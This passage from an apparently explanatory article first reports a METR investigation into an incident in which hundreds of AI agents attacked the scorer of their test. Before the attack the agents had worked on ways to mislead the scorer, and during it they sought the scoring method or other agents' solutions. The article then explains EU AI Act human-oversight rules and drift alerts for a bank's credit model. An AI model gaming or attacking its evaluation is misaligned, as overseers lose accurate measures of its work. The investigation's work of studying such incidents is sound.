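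The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They used other AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labels could overlap, and the labelers marked 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the labelers chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scoring.

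The agents' behaviour supports METR's reading. Before the attack, they had spent most of their joint effort on ways to mislead the scorer. According to Redwood Research's web edition of the report (2026), many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. As with Maxi and his chocolate, their behaviour makes sense only to someone who reasons from what they believed.

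The figures are weaker evidence than the behaviour. METR had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and it often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. All 100 agents joined at about the same time, so they may not represent the roughly 700 that took part.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations like this to establish the conditions under which an incident occurred and how the agent's reasoning developed. Changing one detail would be the best way to test a motive. If the agents wanted to know how the test was scored, telling them at the start should make an attack much less likely, while agents that wanted the answers would attack anyway. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted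 access.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as models that assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, resist relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover.

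The law requires abilities that people may not have. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from existing research that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. To notice an anomaly, an overseer needs to know what is normal for the system. A loan officer without that knowledge will notice decisions that would be odd coming from a colleague, such as refusing a surgeon a loan, but overlook a slow change in decisions that each look reasonable.

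The bank can give her measured expectations instead. Suppose the model refused 20% of self-employed applicants when the bank tested it, and this month it refuses 30 out of 100. A rate that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so a program can alert her even though she saw only one or two such refusals a day and none seemed strange. If the program applies the same threshold to 50 groups of applicants each month, she should expect a false alarm about every two months. When an alert comes, she can run the refused applications through last month's version of the model to find out whether the model or the applicants have changed.
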